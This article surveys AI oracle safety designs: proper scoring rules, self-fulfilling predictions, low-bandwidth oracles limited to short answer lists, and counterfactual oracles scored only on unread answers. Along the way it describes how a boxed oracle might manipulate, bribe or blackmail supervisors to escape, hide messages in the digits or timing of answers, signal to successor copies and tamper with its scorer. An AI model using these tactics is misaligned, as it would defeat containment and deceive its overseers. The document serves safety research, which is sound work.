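# Low-bandwidth oracles: limiting an AI's answers to a few predictions to limit manipulation

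## Oracles, scoring rules and predictions that change their own outcome

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers to questions, which people then decide how to use. The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work began, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) later discussed the idea at length, starting from the worry that nothing obvious stops machine intelligence at the human level. A system far beyond that level would have great power to direct the future by whatever goals it had, and making those goals safe in general had proved harder than expected. Making an oracle safe is a narrower problem than making an AI that acts for itself safe, though they thought even the narrower problem posed considerable challenges.

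The natural precaution is to confine, or "box", the oracle by giving it no network connection, no actuators and only one output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly boxed oracle can affect the world through its answers. A skilled enough oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its supervisors, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These experiments are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that conversation alone can be enough to get an oracle released.

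Nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this and assume the worst case. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one output on the list, labelled *e*, leads to escape and so earns the highest possible reward. Any competent reward-maximiser then picks *e*. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a design that holds up against this oracle should also hold up against weaker ones.

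Influence is any effect an answer has on events because someone reads it. A forecast of rain leads people to carry umbrellas, and any forecast that people use has some influence. Manipulation is choosing an answer for its effect on readers or events rather than because it best reports what the oracle believes. A forecaster who announces rain in order to empty the streets is manipulating, even if it then rains. A manipulative forecast can have the same wording as an ordinary one. They differ in how the forecaster chose the answer, which a reader cannot see from the answer alone.

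### Paying for honesty

Designers who cannot infer an oracle's reasons from its answers can still try to reward it most for answering honestly. Scoring rules, the tool for doing this, came from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

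A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper, in the usual definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, if no other forecast does equally well. (Some of the literature counts penalties and minimises them. Here a higher score is better.)

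Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general recipe. Let F be the quantity in question, say a share price in three months' time, and let o be the number the oracle reports. Take any function g that is differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upward everywhere, and write g′ for its slope. Then

S(F,o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

is a proper scoring rule: the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

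The score is the height at F of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. Because the line is straight, averaging the score over the possible values of F gives the line's height at the average of F. The graph of g curves upward, so it lies above each tangent line except where they touch. The average score therefore can't exceed the height of the graph at the average of F, and it reaches that height only if the line touches the graph there. So the oracle does best by reporting the average. For a yes-or-no event, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the average is the event's probability.

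With g(o) = o², the recipe gives 2oF − o², which is the same as F² − (F − o)². The oracle has no control over F², so that term can go, and what remains is the familiar squared-error score, −(F − o)². Suppose an oracle believes that an event has a 70% chance:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
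| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The last column is the expected score, which is 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second. Reporting a probability other than 0.7 lowers the expected score by the square of the distance from 0.7, so the oracle does best by reporting honestly. Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. For example, a rule could give a report of o a score of o if the event happens and 1 − o if it does not. The expected score would then be 0.3 + 0.4o, which is largest at o = 1, so an oracle that is 70% sure would report certainty.

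Under mild smoothness conditions, every score that rewards reporting the average has the form given by this recipe, up to its sign and a term that depends only on the outcome. This is a theorem of Savage's from 1971, which appears in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). The designer's only real choice is therefore the shape of g. Choosing g(o) = o ln o + (1 − o) ln(1 − o) gives the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to what happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that the loss used to train current language models is this same quantity with its sign reversed.

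All of this depends on the proviso in the definition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces it to McCarthy's 1956 paper, which lists among its assumptions that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The worked example used this assumption twice. The chance of the event stayed at 70% in every row of the table, whatever the oracle reported, and F² dropped out because the report could not change F. The assumption is safe for a weather forecaster but usually not for an oracle, because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

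### Forecasts that move their target

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does the thing it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. After a concert, the main road is partly blocked, and a navigation app tells everyone that a small country road is the fastest way home. So many drivers believe it that the country road jams.

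Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app announces a probability p that the country road will jam, and that more drivers stay away when the announced risk is higher. The real chance of a jam is 80% if the app announces 0% and 20% if it announces 100%, and it falls in a straight line in between, so f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. This f is the reaction function, which maps each possible forecast to the probabilities that hold once that forecast is known. (It is unrelated to the F above.) If the app announces 80%, many drivers stay away and the true chance is 32%. If the app corrects its forecast to 32% the next night, drivers come back and the chance is about 61%. The only forecast that stays correct once drivers hear it is 50%, because f(0.5) = 0.5.

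A forecast that is still correct after it is announced is a self-consistent answer, or fixed point: f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty, so an answer is honest if the forecaster still believes it after giving it. It is hard to think of a better standard, because the probability depends on what the app says, and the app therefore has no single probability to report beforehand.

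A self-consistent answer does not always exist. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic forecast in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the announced chance of many cases exceeds 50%. Many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, so the true chance is zero if the forecast is above 50% and 100% if it is not. No forecast is correct, because the authorities' response changes abruptly at 50%. If f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the result, a self-consistent answer always exists. For a single probability, this is because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. If f also shrinks every change, as in the driving example, where moving the forecast by ten points moves the result by six, there is exactly one self-consistent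 answer. Otherwise there can be several. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where a newspaper's forecast affects whether readers withdraw their money, 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if announced.

Rubi and Johannes, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, observe that scoring an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. The oracle can have this incentive without wanting to escape or having any goal beyond its score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows, in a simple model of an expert whose forecasts affect events, that proper scoring rules do not by themselves remove the incentive.

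### An older quarrel about public forecasts

Economists argued about predictions that change their own outcome long before anyone applied the idea to machines. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, claimed in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it forecast.

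Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or rally them to the underdog. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the Grunberg–Modigliani model. A public prediction P of a price affects what suppliers expect and therefore what they decide, which in turn affects the actual price, p = R(P). The prediction is correct if R(P) = P. R is the reaction function again, for a price instead of a probability, and a correct prediction again exists if R is continuous and bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events was the ordinary one of making a correct private prediction.

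That result settled less than it seemed to. Some critics cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) think the continuous reactions it assumes are so unlike real social behaviour that it rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera argues that to find the correct prediction, the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn that much.

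Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, largely answers the worries about continuity and knowledge. An algorithm can learn from observed reactions to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, across a rich set of statistical checks, even when the reactions are discontinuous and the forecaster does not know them in advance. It does this by making the forecasts partly random. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly more. Many cases would then follow half the time, as forecast, but anyone who knew how the coin fell could have predicted the outcome exactly. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass such checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

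The 1954 papers examined whether a correct public forecast exists, and did not need to consider what the forecaster would prefer to say. With an oracle, we have to consider that preference, which also changes the significance of Palacio-Vera's objection about knowledge. An oracle capable enough to know the reaction function can find a self-consistent answer, but it can also predict the effects of every other answer.

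### Bits and episodes

Bandwidth, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and a choice among 1,024 items carries 10. A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits, while whole percentages spread over three outcomes allow 5,151 combinations, or about 12.3 bits. A 500-character message in plain letters and spaces carries nearly 2,400 bits. Rounding matters because the digits of a probability given to fifty decimal places could hold a short message. Bandwidth measures how many different answers an oracle could give, not how much effect any one of them would have.

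An episodic oracle tries to maximize only its score on the current question, which is settled before anyone asks the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this crucial. An oracle that also tried to maximize later rewards might give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together lead to a dangerous outcome, or might deliberately give a bad forecast now to make a later question easier. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many ways of training an oracle produce this focus on the current question by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

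Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper contains both of the main responses to these problems. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list, L, that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The choice between them depends partly on how much an answer of a few bits can influence people, and on whether scoring for accuracy keeps an oracle honest once people react to its answers, especially when any of several answers would come true if given. It also depends on whether many short answers can add up to the long one the designers meant to rule out, and on how much useful work an oracle can do under either restriction.

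## The case for restricting the answers

An early version of the low-bandwidth oracle, which Stuart Armstrong called a "confirmed selective oracle", could only pick a name from a list. Suppose a user lists 1,000 stocks and asks the oracle which will rise most over the coming year. The oracle names one stock. A year later, the user types in that stock's rank among the 1,000, and the oracle's only objective is to make the number typed in as small as possible.

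This arrangement is appealing because nobody has to define truth. A designer who wants honest answers in ordinary prose must specify what counts as misleading and find a judge who can recognise it in the writing of an AI cleverer than the judge. Here the market determines the ranking, and the user only records it. If the chosen stock ranks first out of 1,000, no answer to that question could have been better, whatever reasoning produced it.

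Armstrong did not think the objective itself was safe, because an oracle whose objective is to have a person type a low number would have reason to take control of the keyboard. He therefore attached conditions. The designers must contain the oracle physically and leave it no other way to communicate, so it can't ask what a question means. People should observe it as little as possible. The designers must reset it completely between questions and make sure that it shares no lasting goal with copies of itself. They must also keep the list of answers short and recognize that the oracle will choose any answer that would let it escape and gain power.

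The user checks the ranking after people have heard the answer and perhaps bought the stock, so the oracle has to find the stock that will do best once it has been named. This can reduce performance. An oracle might be able to identify the best stock if nobody hears its answer, but only a top-ten stock if people do. Armstrong accepts this because a top-ten stock out of 1,000 is still a very good tip.

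*Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) included a "Verified Selective Agent" among three ways of getting safe information out of an oracle. Armstrong judged that the design would tolerate a slightly imperfect implementation, as long as its users followed the protocol. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper, revised in 2018, explicitly modelled what the design has to prevent.

### Taking the dangerous answer off the list

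Armstrong and O'Rourke start from their worst case, in which a capable oracle always picks the output *e* that leads to its escape. Making the oracle more capable only makes it better at finding *e*. Penalising manipulative answers does not help much, because an oracle that has escaped and controls its own reward can ignore the penalty.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose restricting what the oracle can choose from without changing its objective. An unrestricted oracle picks the output with the highest expected reward from the set O of all possible outputs, and that output is *e*. If the designers build the output channel to pass only answers on a list L that excludes *e*, the oracle picks the member of L with the highest expected reward. However intelligent the oracle is, it cannot choose *e*, because intelligence helps it choose well within L but doesn't add answers to L. This is why they recommend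 the design for oracles at every level of ability, up to potential superintelligence.

For the argument to hold, the designers need to know very little about the oracle's psychology. It holds even if the oracle optimizes only for its reward and has no aversion to deceiving people. But the designers must know that L contains no *e* and that the oracle can't bypass the output channel. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an oracle that can choose when to reply can encode a message in the length of the delay.

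A version of the paper that Armstrong announced in the LessWrong post *Oracle paper* treats the problem as one of cryptography. Alice asks the questions. An eavesdropper, Eve, is on the oracle's side and will reward it if she learns a key, K. Alice wants a useful answer that does not reveal K, so the low-bandwidth design limits how much information the oracle can transmit. Whether an answer from a given list can convey K is a more precise question than whether an answer could talk somebody into something. But persuasion, unlike a key, can work partially, so a list too short to convey K may still allow smaller effects on the people who read the answer.

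The design is not meant to remove those smaller effects. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) accepts influence as part of an oracle's purpose and sees the problem as the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong similarly accepts that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is a self-confirming prediction, but argues that there is little room for manipulation because there are few possible answers.

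### Two ways to draw up the list

One way to build L is to vet each answer. A person can read 1,000 stock names in an afternoon and ask, for each, what would happen if everybody believed that this was the stock to buy. The people who wrote the list also chose all the wording, which can itself influence readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom over its phrasing that aims for the answer most likely to come true may well choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

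A list of permitted answers that is safe for one question may be unsafe for another, so the questions need vetting as well as the answers. For example, "yes" is harmless as a reply to "Will it rain on Tuesday?" but could be disastrous as a reply to "Should we connect you to the network?"

The other way is to limit the length of answers. If the designers have a view about the shortest message that could be dangerous, they can admit every shorter message without reading any of them. This scales far better than vetting, since there are more than 10^71 strings of 50 letters and spaces, too many to check one by one. But safety then depends on a single estimate, which people must make about the persuasive powers of something more intelligent than they are. Even a limit of 50 characters would admit "connect me to the network and I will cure cancer", which has 48. Nobody has measured the shortest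 dangerous message, so the sensible response is to set the limit far below any guess, and L is then often short enough to vet anyway.

Restricting the oracle to numerical answers is no substitute for either method. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong imagines a company owner who asks an AI for next year's profit and receives the figure £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and replacing each number with the letter at that position in the alphabet gives SUPERINT. The owner reads this as a hint and builds a superintelligence, which then earns exactly the forecast profit. Armstrong adds that the AI need not be malicious or even want a superintelligence. It only has to predict that this figure, unlike most others, would turn out to be correct. If the owner had offered it five broad profit ranges to choose from, the AI could not have sent the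 message.

### One question at a time

The argument about L covers a single choice, so it depends on the reward being episodic. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that there is no safety if the reward is not episodic at all, because the oracle can leak K "bit by bit if needed".

In practice, an episodic reward requires the users to settle each question before they ask the next, so a question about next year's best stock ties up the oracle for a year. For a question about a policy's effects over thirty years, the users would have to wait thirty years or have someone estimate the result early. If they used an estimate, the oracle would be predicting that estimate and could gain by influencing the person who makes it.

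Designers can enforce the timetable, but that does not ensure that the oracle cares only about the current episode. One reader of *Oracle paper* raised this with Armstrong, suggesting that an oracle could answer K to every question until Alice eventually read it. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward does not care what happens eventually. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well, since the scheme would not hinder many other dangerous oracles. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory write an episodic one, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training.

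This answer holds for the reward function, but it does not show that a system trained on an episodic reward will end up wanting only that reward. Rubi and Johannes consider that focus quite likely necessary for a safe oracle. The low-bandwidth design therefore rests on a large assumption about the oracle's motives, that it wants only its episodic reward, though it assumes almost nothing else about them.

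### A reward for ranking

For questions like the one about stocks, Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the selective oracle's rank into a reward between 0 and 1. If the oracle names item *o*, and *o* turns out to have rank r(*o*) among the items on the list, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

First place gives (|L| − 1)/(|L| − 1), which is 1, and last place gives 0. Take a list of five stocks with the following invented returns over the year:

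| Stock named | Return | Rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12% | 1 | (5 − 1)/4 = 1 |
| B | +9% | 2 | (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75 |
| C | +4% | 3 | (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 |
| D | −1% | 4 | (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 |
| E | −6% | 5 | (5 − 5)/4 = 0 |

The reward falls by a constant 0.25 with each place, so an oracle that is unsure about the future names the stock with the best average rank, which may not be the one most likely to come first. Suppose stock A has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, while stock B is certain to come second. Naming A has an expected reward of 0.4 and naming B has 0.75, so the oracle names B, although B cannot come first. A user who wanted the stock most likely to come first would have to set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for every other place.

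The size of the steps also matters if the oracle is slightly non-episodic, meaning that it gives most weight to its reward on the current question but a little to later rewards. Such an oracle might name B when it predicts that A will win, as a signal to its successors. With five stocks, this lowers its current reward by 0.25. If all later rewards together have a weight of less than 0.25, it can't gain enough from them to make up for the loss. With 1,000 stocks, slipping one place lowers the reward by only about 0.001, so a much smaller weight on later rewards would be enough to make the signal worthwhile.

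Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise Alice to shorten the list further when she doubts that the reward is fully episodic. They also advise her to choose questions with a clear winner. If the oracle predicts that A and B will do almost equally well, it loses almost no reward by naming one instead of the other, however short the list is, so it can use that choice to signal.

### A name or a spread of probabilities

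An oracle can also express uncertainty while keeping to a short list of answers. Suppose a share costs £100 today, and the user divides its possible prices a year from now into four ranges: below £80, £80 to £100, £100 to £120, and above £120. The oracle gives these ranges probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. At the end of the year, a proper scoring rule, such as the squared-error score, compares the forecast with the price. This score assigns 1 to the range that occurred and 0 to the others, adds up the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities, and makes the total negative. If the price ends at £110, the score is −(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04), or −0.50. If the stated probabilities are the oracle's actual estimates, its expected score is −0.70 for reporting them and −1.20 for claiming to be certain of the £100 to £120 range.

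When the oracle picks one stock from a list of five, the user learns only that it is expected to do well compared with the others. All five might still fall. The spread of probabilities gives a stock's chance of rising as 60% and its chance of losing more than a fifth of its value as 10%, so a cautious investor and a reckless one can each draw their own conclusion. But it covers only one stock, so the user would need five such forecasts to compare all five.

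It also needs a longer list than one of five names. There are 286 ways to spread probabilities over four ranges in steps of ten percentage points, and 176,851 in steps of one point. According to *The query complexity of scoring rules* (2014), writing out a probability for every outcome is feasible only when there are few outcomes. When there are many, an expert can supply an algorithm that computes the probability of whichever outcome the user asks about. This is sensible for a human expert, but a program written by an oracle would be the kind of long, free-form message that L is meant to exclude.

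The two rewards also give the oracle different incentives to manipulate the market. The ranking reward is higher if the announcement helps the named stock outperform the others, while the scoring rule gives a higher reward if the announcement makes the price easier to predict. Under the scoring rule, a predictable crash would be rewarded as much as a predictable rise.

### Questions that suit the design

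The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those whose answers stay the same whether or not they are announced. A laboratory might ask which of five compounds will bind most strongly to a protein in next month's tests. If the laboratory tests all five in the same way whatever the oracle answers, announcing the answer cannot affect the chemistry or change which compound has the best expected rank.

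Most questions about people and markets do not meet this standard, so Armstrong and O'Rourke define a weaker condition, "top answer preserving". A question meets it if the answer that would have ranked first without any announcement still ranks first after the oracle announces it, even if the announcement changes the outcome in other ways.

Asking an oracle which of five large companies will earn the most next year would normally be acceptable. Some customers and investors may respond to the forecast, but a company with a comfortable lead will keep it. *Predicting perverse donors* argues more generally that forecasts seldom change outcomes much, because large decisions usually involve several people with settled goals. Where predictions do fulfil themselves, notably in politics, the outcome was often already close.

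The same post gives an example that fails, which is to ask for the most undervalued stock on an exchange. Buyers rush to the stock that the oracle names, its price rises, and it is no longer the most undervalued. The five stocks from before show what this does to the reward. The columns below give the reward for naming each stock when the announcement has no effect, when it takes four percentage points off the return of the stock named, and when it adds four:

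| Stock named | No effect | Announcement subtracts 4 points | Announcement adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (+12%) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B (+9%) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C (+4%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (−1%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E (−6%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the announcement subtracts four points, naming A lowers it to 8%, behind B. The question is then not top answer preserving. No answer earns the full reward, and the oracle has no reason to prefer A to B.

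Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small oracle to name the most profitable company in a list of 14 numbered companies, drawn at random in each episode. Before any effect from the oracle's answer, a lower number meant a higher profit. In the first version of the task, the answer had no effect on profits, so the right answer was always the lowest number. In the second version, naming an even-numbered company added 10 to its profit and naming an odd-numbered one subtracted 10, so the right answer was usually the lowest even number. If the two lowest numbers were 3 and 8, for example, the oracle had to name 8 to be right, although company 3 would have earned more if the oracle had named neither. The trained oracle was more accurate in the first version, which Armstrong and O'Rourke attributed to the second being more complicated. The oracle was a toy program with no skill at deception, but the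 reward for accuracy still favoured answers that depended partly on how naming a company would change its profit.

The design is also poorly suited to warnings, for a related reason. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want a prediction that helps them prevent what it predicts. Suppose a city asks an oracle which of five bridges is most likely to fail this year, and rewards it if the bridge it names fails. Engineers will try to repair whichever bridge it names, so the oracle does best by naming one they cannot fix in time, even if another bridge is in greater danger and a warning would save it.

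Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where naming an outcome makes it likely. In the last column of the table, naming B lifts it from 9% to 13%, past A's 12%, so B earns the full reward, as A does. A is still first if the oracle names it, so the question satisfies the top-answer-preserving condition, but the oracle can now get a perfect score without finding the best stock. With a stronger reaction, C, D and E would earn the full reward too. Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle whose stock price forecasts come true because people buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall. They also point to actual prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a romantic partner. A high probability suggests that the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, and either could affect who gets in touch.

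Even with such a question, an allowed list gives users one protection that an unrestricted oracle does not. The oracle could bring about an outcome by naming it only if that outcome is on the list, which people write beforehand, and they can remove any outcome they would not be willing to see come true.

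## The case for removing the motive

Restricting an oracle to a short list of possible answers limits which outcomes it can help cause by predicting them, but it doesn't change how the oracle is rewarded. An oracle scored on accuracy still gains whenever its answer helps bring about what it predicts. The rival approach leaves the answers unrestricted but ensures that the oracle gains nothing from anyone reading them. If that works, the designers don't need to know which answers are dangerous, because the oracle has no reason to look for them.

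The crudest way to remove the motive is to switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such an oracle has no reason to pick *e*, the output that leads to its escape, because its episode ends before escaping could increase its reward. But it also has no reason to give a useful answer.

### Scoring only what nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle restores the reason to answer well. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone and sends it only to an automatic scorer, which waits to see what happens and pays the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

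R = I_E × S(F,o),

where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the chance of an erasure is 1%. The expected reward for reporting o is then 0.01 times the expected score of o when nobody reads it, plus 0.99 times zero. The second term is zero whatever the oracle reports, and multiplying the first by 0.01 doesn't change which report makes it largest, so the oracle should report whatever scores best when nobody reads it. An unread report can't affect F, which is the condition that proper scoring rules need and that oracles usually break. The best report is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle now has no reason to output *e*, because it earns nothing if people read it, and nobody lets the oracle out if they don't.

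People use only the answers for which the oracle gets no reward. Those answers are good only because the oracle cannot predict whether an answer will be erased. If it could, it might write anything when it expected people to read the answer. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw that determines whether an answer is erased. Under the squared-error score, an oracle that could prevent erasures would usually gain by doing so, because it would then receive zero, the best possible score.

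Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the incentive to manipulate as arrows from the oracle's answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward. In their example, an oracle predicts that a stock will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the prediction enough, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle receives full reward. Their diagram of the counterfactual oracle has two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, and no arrow runs from the answer to that copy. The prediction could still ruin the company, because the design doesn't reduce the answer's influence, but the oracle would get no reward for it and so has one less motive to manipulate.

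Because safety no longer depends on a list of allowed answers, the oracle can give long ones. Users can ask several questions at once and have the scorer add up the scores. When there is no erasure, they can also start another oracle immediately, whereas users of a low-bandwidth oracle must first wait for the outcome.

In return, people have to act without the answer whenever it is erased. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure and the scorer can read the result. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could predict this and would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

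A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested avoiding this by having the oracle assume that nobody will read any of its future answers either. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing an event with probability εⁿ, where ε is the chance of one erasure and n is the number of questions. If the chance of erasure is 1% and there are three questions, that is one in a million. By then, the person asking would have seen every answer erased and would probably be behaving oddly, and all the answers would describe that situation. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again.

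### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its task was to forecast the profit of any one of 26 invented companies. When nobody read the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i, so the first company earned 25 and the last earned nothing. When people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

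actual profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast,

where the baseline is what the company would have earned with no forecast.

For the company with a baseline of 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, because that is correct every time the scorer checks. When people read that forecast, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would not fix the error, since the profit would then be 8.88. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

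During training, the network's error after erasures fell to zero, while its error on forecasts that people read levelled off well above zero. More training could not have removed the remaining error, because under this formula a company whose forecast equals its baseline always earns 30% more than forecast. The experiment shows that the oracle learns to report what profits would be if its forecast were erased. It does not test whether erasure would restrain an oracle capable of manipulation, because this network could only map company numbers to profits.

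The design can work without a reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor could be used instead, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. The oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever an erasure happens, the designers add a special marker to the record. The oracle always predicts as if the marker had just appeared, even when people are about to read the prediction. This works if, given the marker, the chance of each possible next observation is the same whatever the oracle predicted.

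Armstrong thinks these answers are also easier to interpret, because the user knows that the prediction is what would have happened if nobody had seen it. To know where a self-consistent prediction will fall, the user would have to understand in some detail how the world reacts to predictions.

A user can also ask for the prediction with and without the marker, and Armstrong suggests using the difference to estimate how manipulative a prediction might be. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5. But an oracle that honestly reported its self-consistent forecast would produce the same gap, so the gap measures how much the prediction influences the outcome, which shows where manipulation would be possible.

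### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks for an answer and reads it knows all along that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. The investor who reads a forecast of 6 will see a profit of 7.8. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer. If several values would each come true when reported, the oracle would report them as a set.

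How much this matters depends on the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a low-bandwidth oracle and a counterfactual one give the same answer if announcing it would not change which item on a list comes first. For warnings, the user wants to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. The city with five bridges would learn which one would fail if nobody were warned, and could repair it.

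The epidemic example, where no forecast is self-consistent, is an even stronger case for the counterfactual oracle. If the authorities would do nothing without a forecast, many cases would be certain, so the oracle reports a 100% chance of many cases. The authorities read this and impose distancing, which prevents those cases. Although the forecast does not match what happened, it gave the authorities the information they needed.

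The objection is much stronger when the user needs to know how people will react to the answer. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. The answer will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. A counterfactual forecast leaves her to work out that reaction herself, which may be the harder half of the problem.

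The world in which nobody reads the oracle's answer can also be unusual. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that people who see a blank screen may routinely turn to another oracle, which makes the answers harder to interpret. If a whole industry came to depend on a counterfactual oracle, the oracle would forecast only what happens on days when the service is down.

### Learning from rare erasures

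A counterfactual oracle that learns only from erasures learns slowly. With one question a day and a 1% chance of erasure, the scorer checks an answer about every hundred days. Armstrong and O'Rourke mark their learning curve every 500 erasures, and at that rate the first 500 would take about 137 years. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but people would more often have to act without the answers they wanted.

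However, much of the learning can happen before anyone uses the oracle. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system is rewarded for matching labels, meaning correct answers that come from another source. In these terms, an erasure means that the designers have picked the current question as a training example. Ordinary training data will also work if the oracle's output cannot affect the labels. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system trained on such labels continues to act as if its answers had no effect, even if they do have an effect once it is in use.

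Random erasures are then needed only to keep the training up to date. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* lists the familiar problem that old data become less relevant as the world changes. Picking training examples at random from the live questions, after the system has answered, prevents it from behaving well in training and differently in use, unless it can predict which questions will be picked.

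*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle plans for an imagined world in which people see a blank screen. Nobody sees one in the real world, so the oracle has no direct data on how people would act if they did. But it can learn from the many past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

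Slow learning therefore looks manageable. A worse problem is that training may not produce an oracle with the intended motive at all. Dai said it was wrong or misleading to call the design safe while this was unsettled. The researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical system, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Christiano replied that the usual training method would not optimise for tampering, so the question was really what goals the trained system ends up with. Dai then concluded that training has to find a system that tries to be accurate while ignoring any power it has to change the correct answer, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

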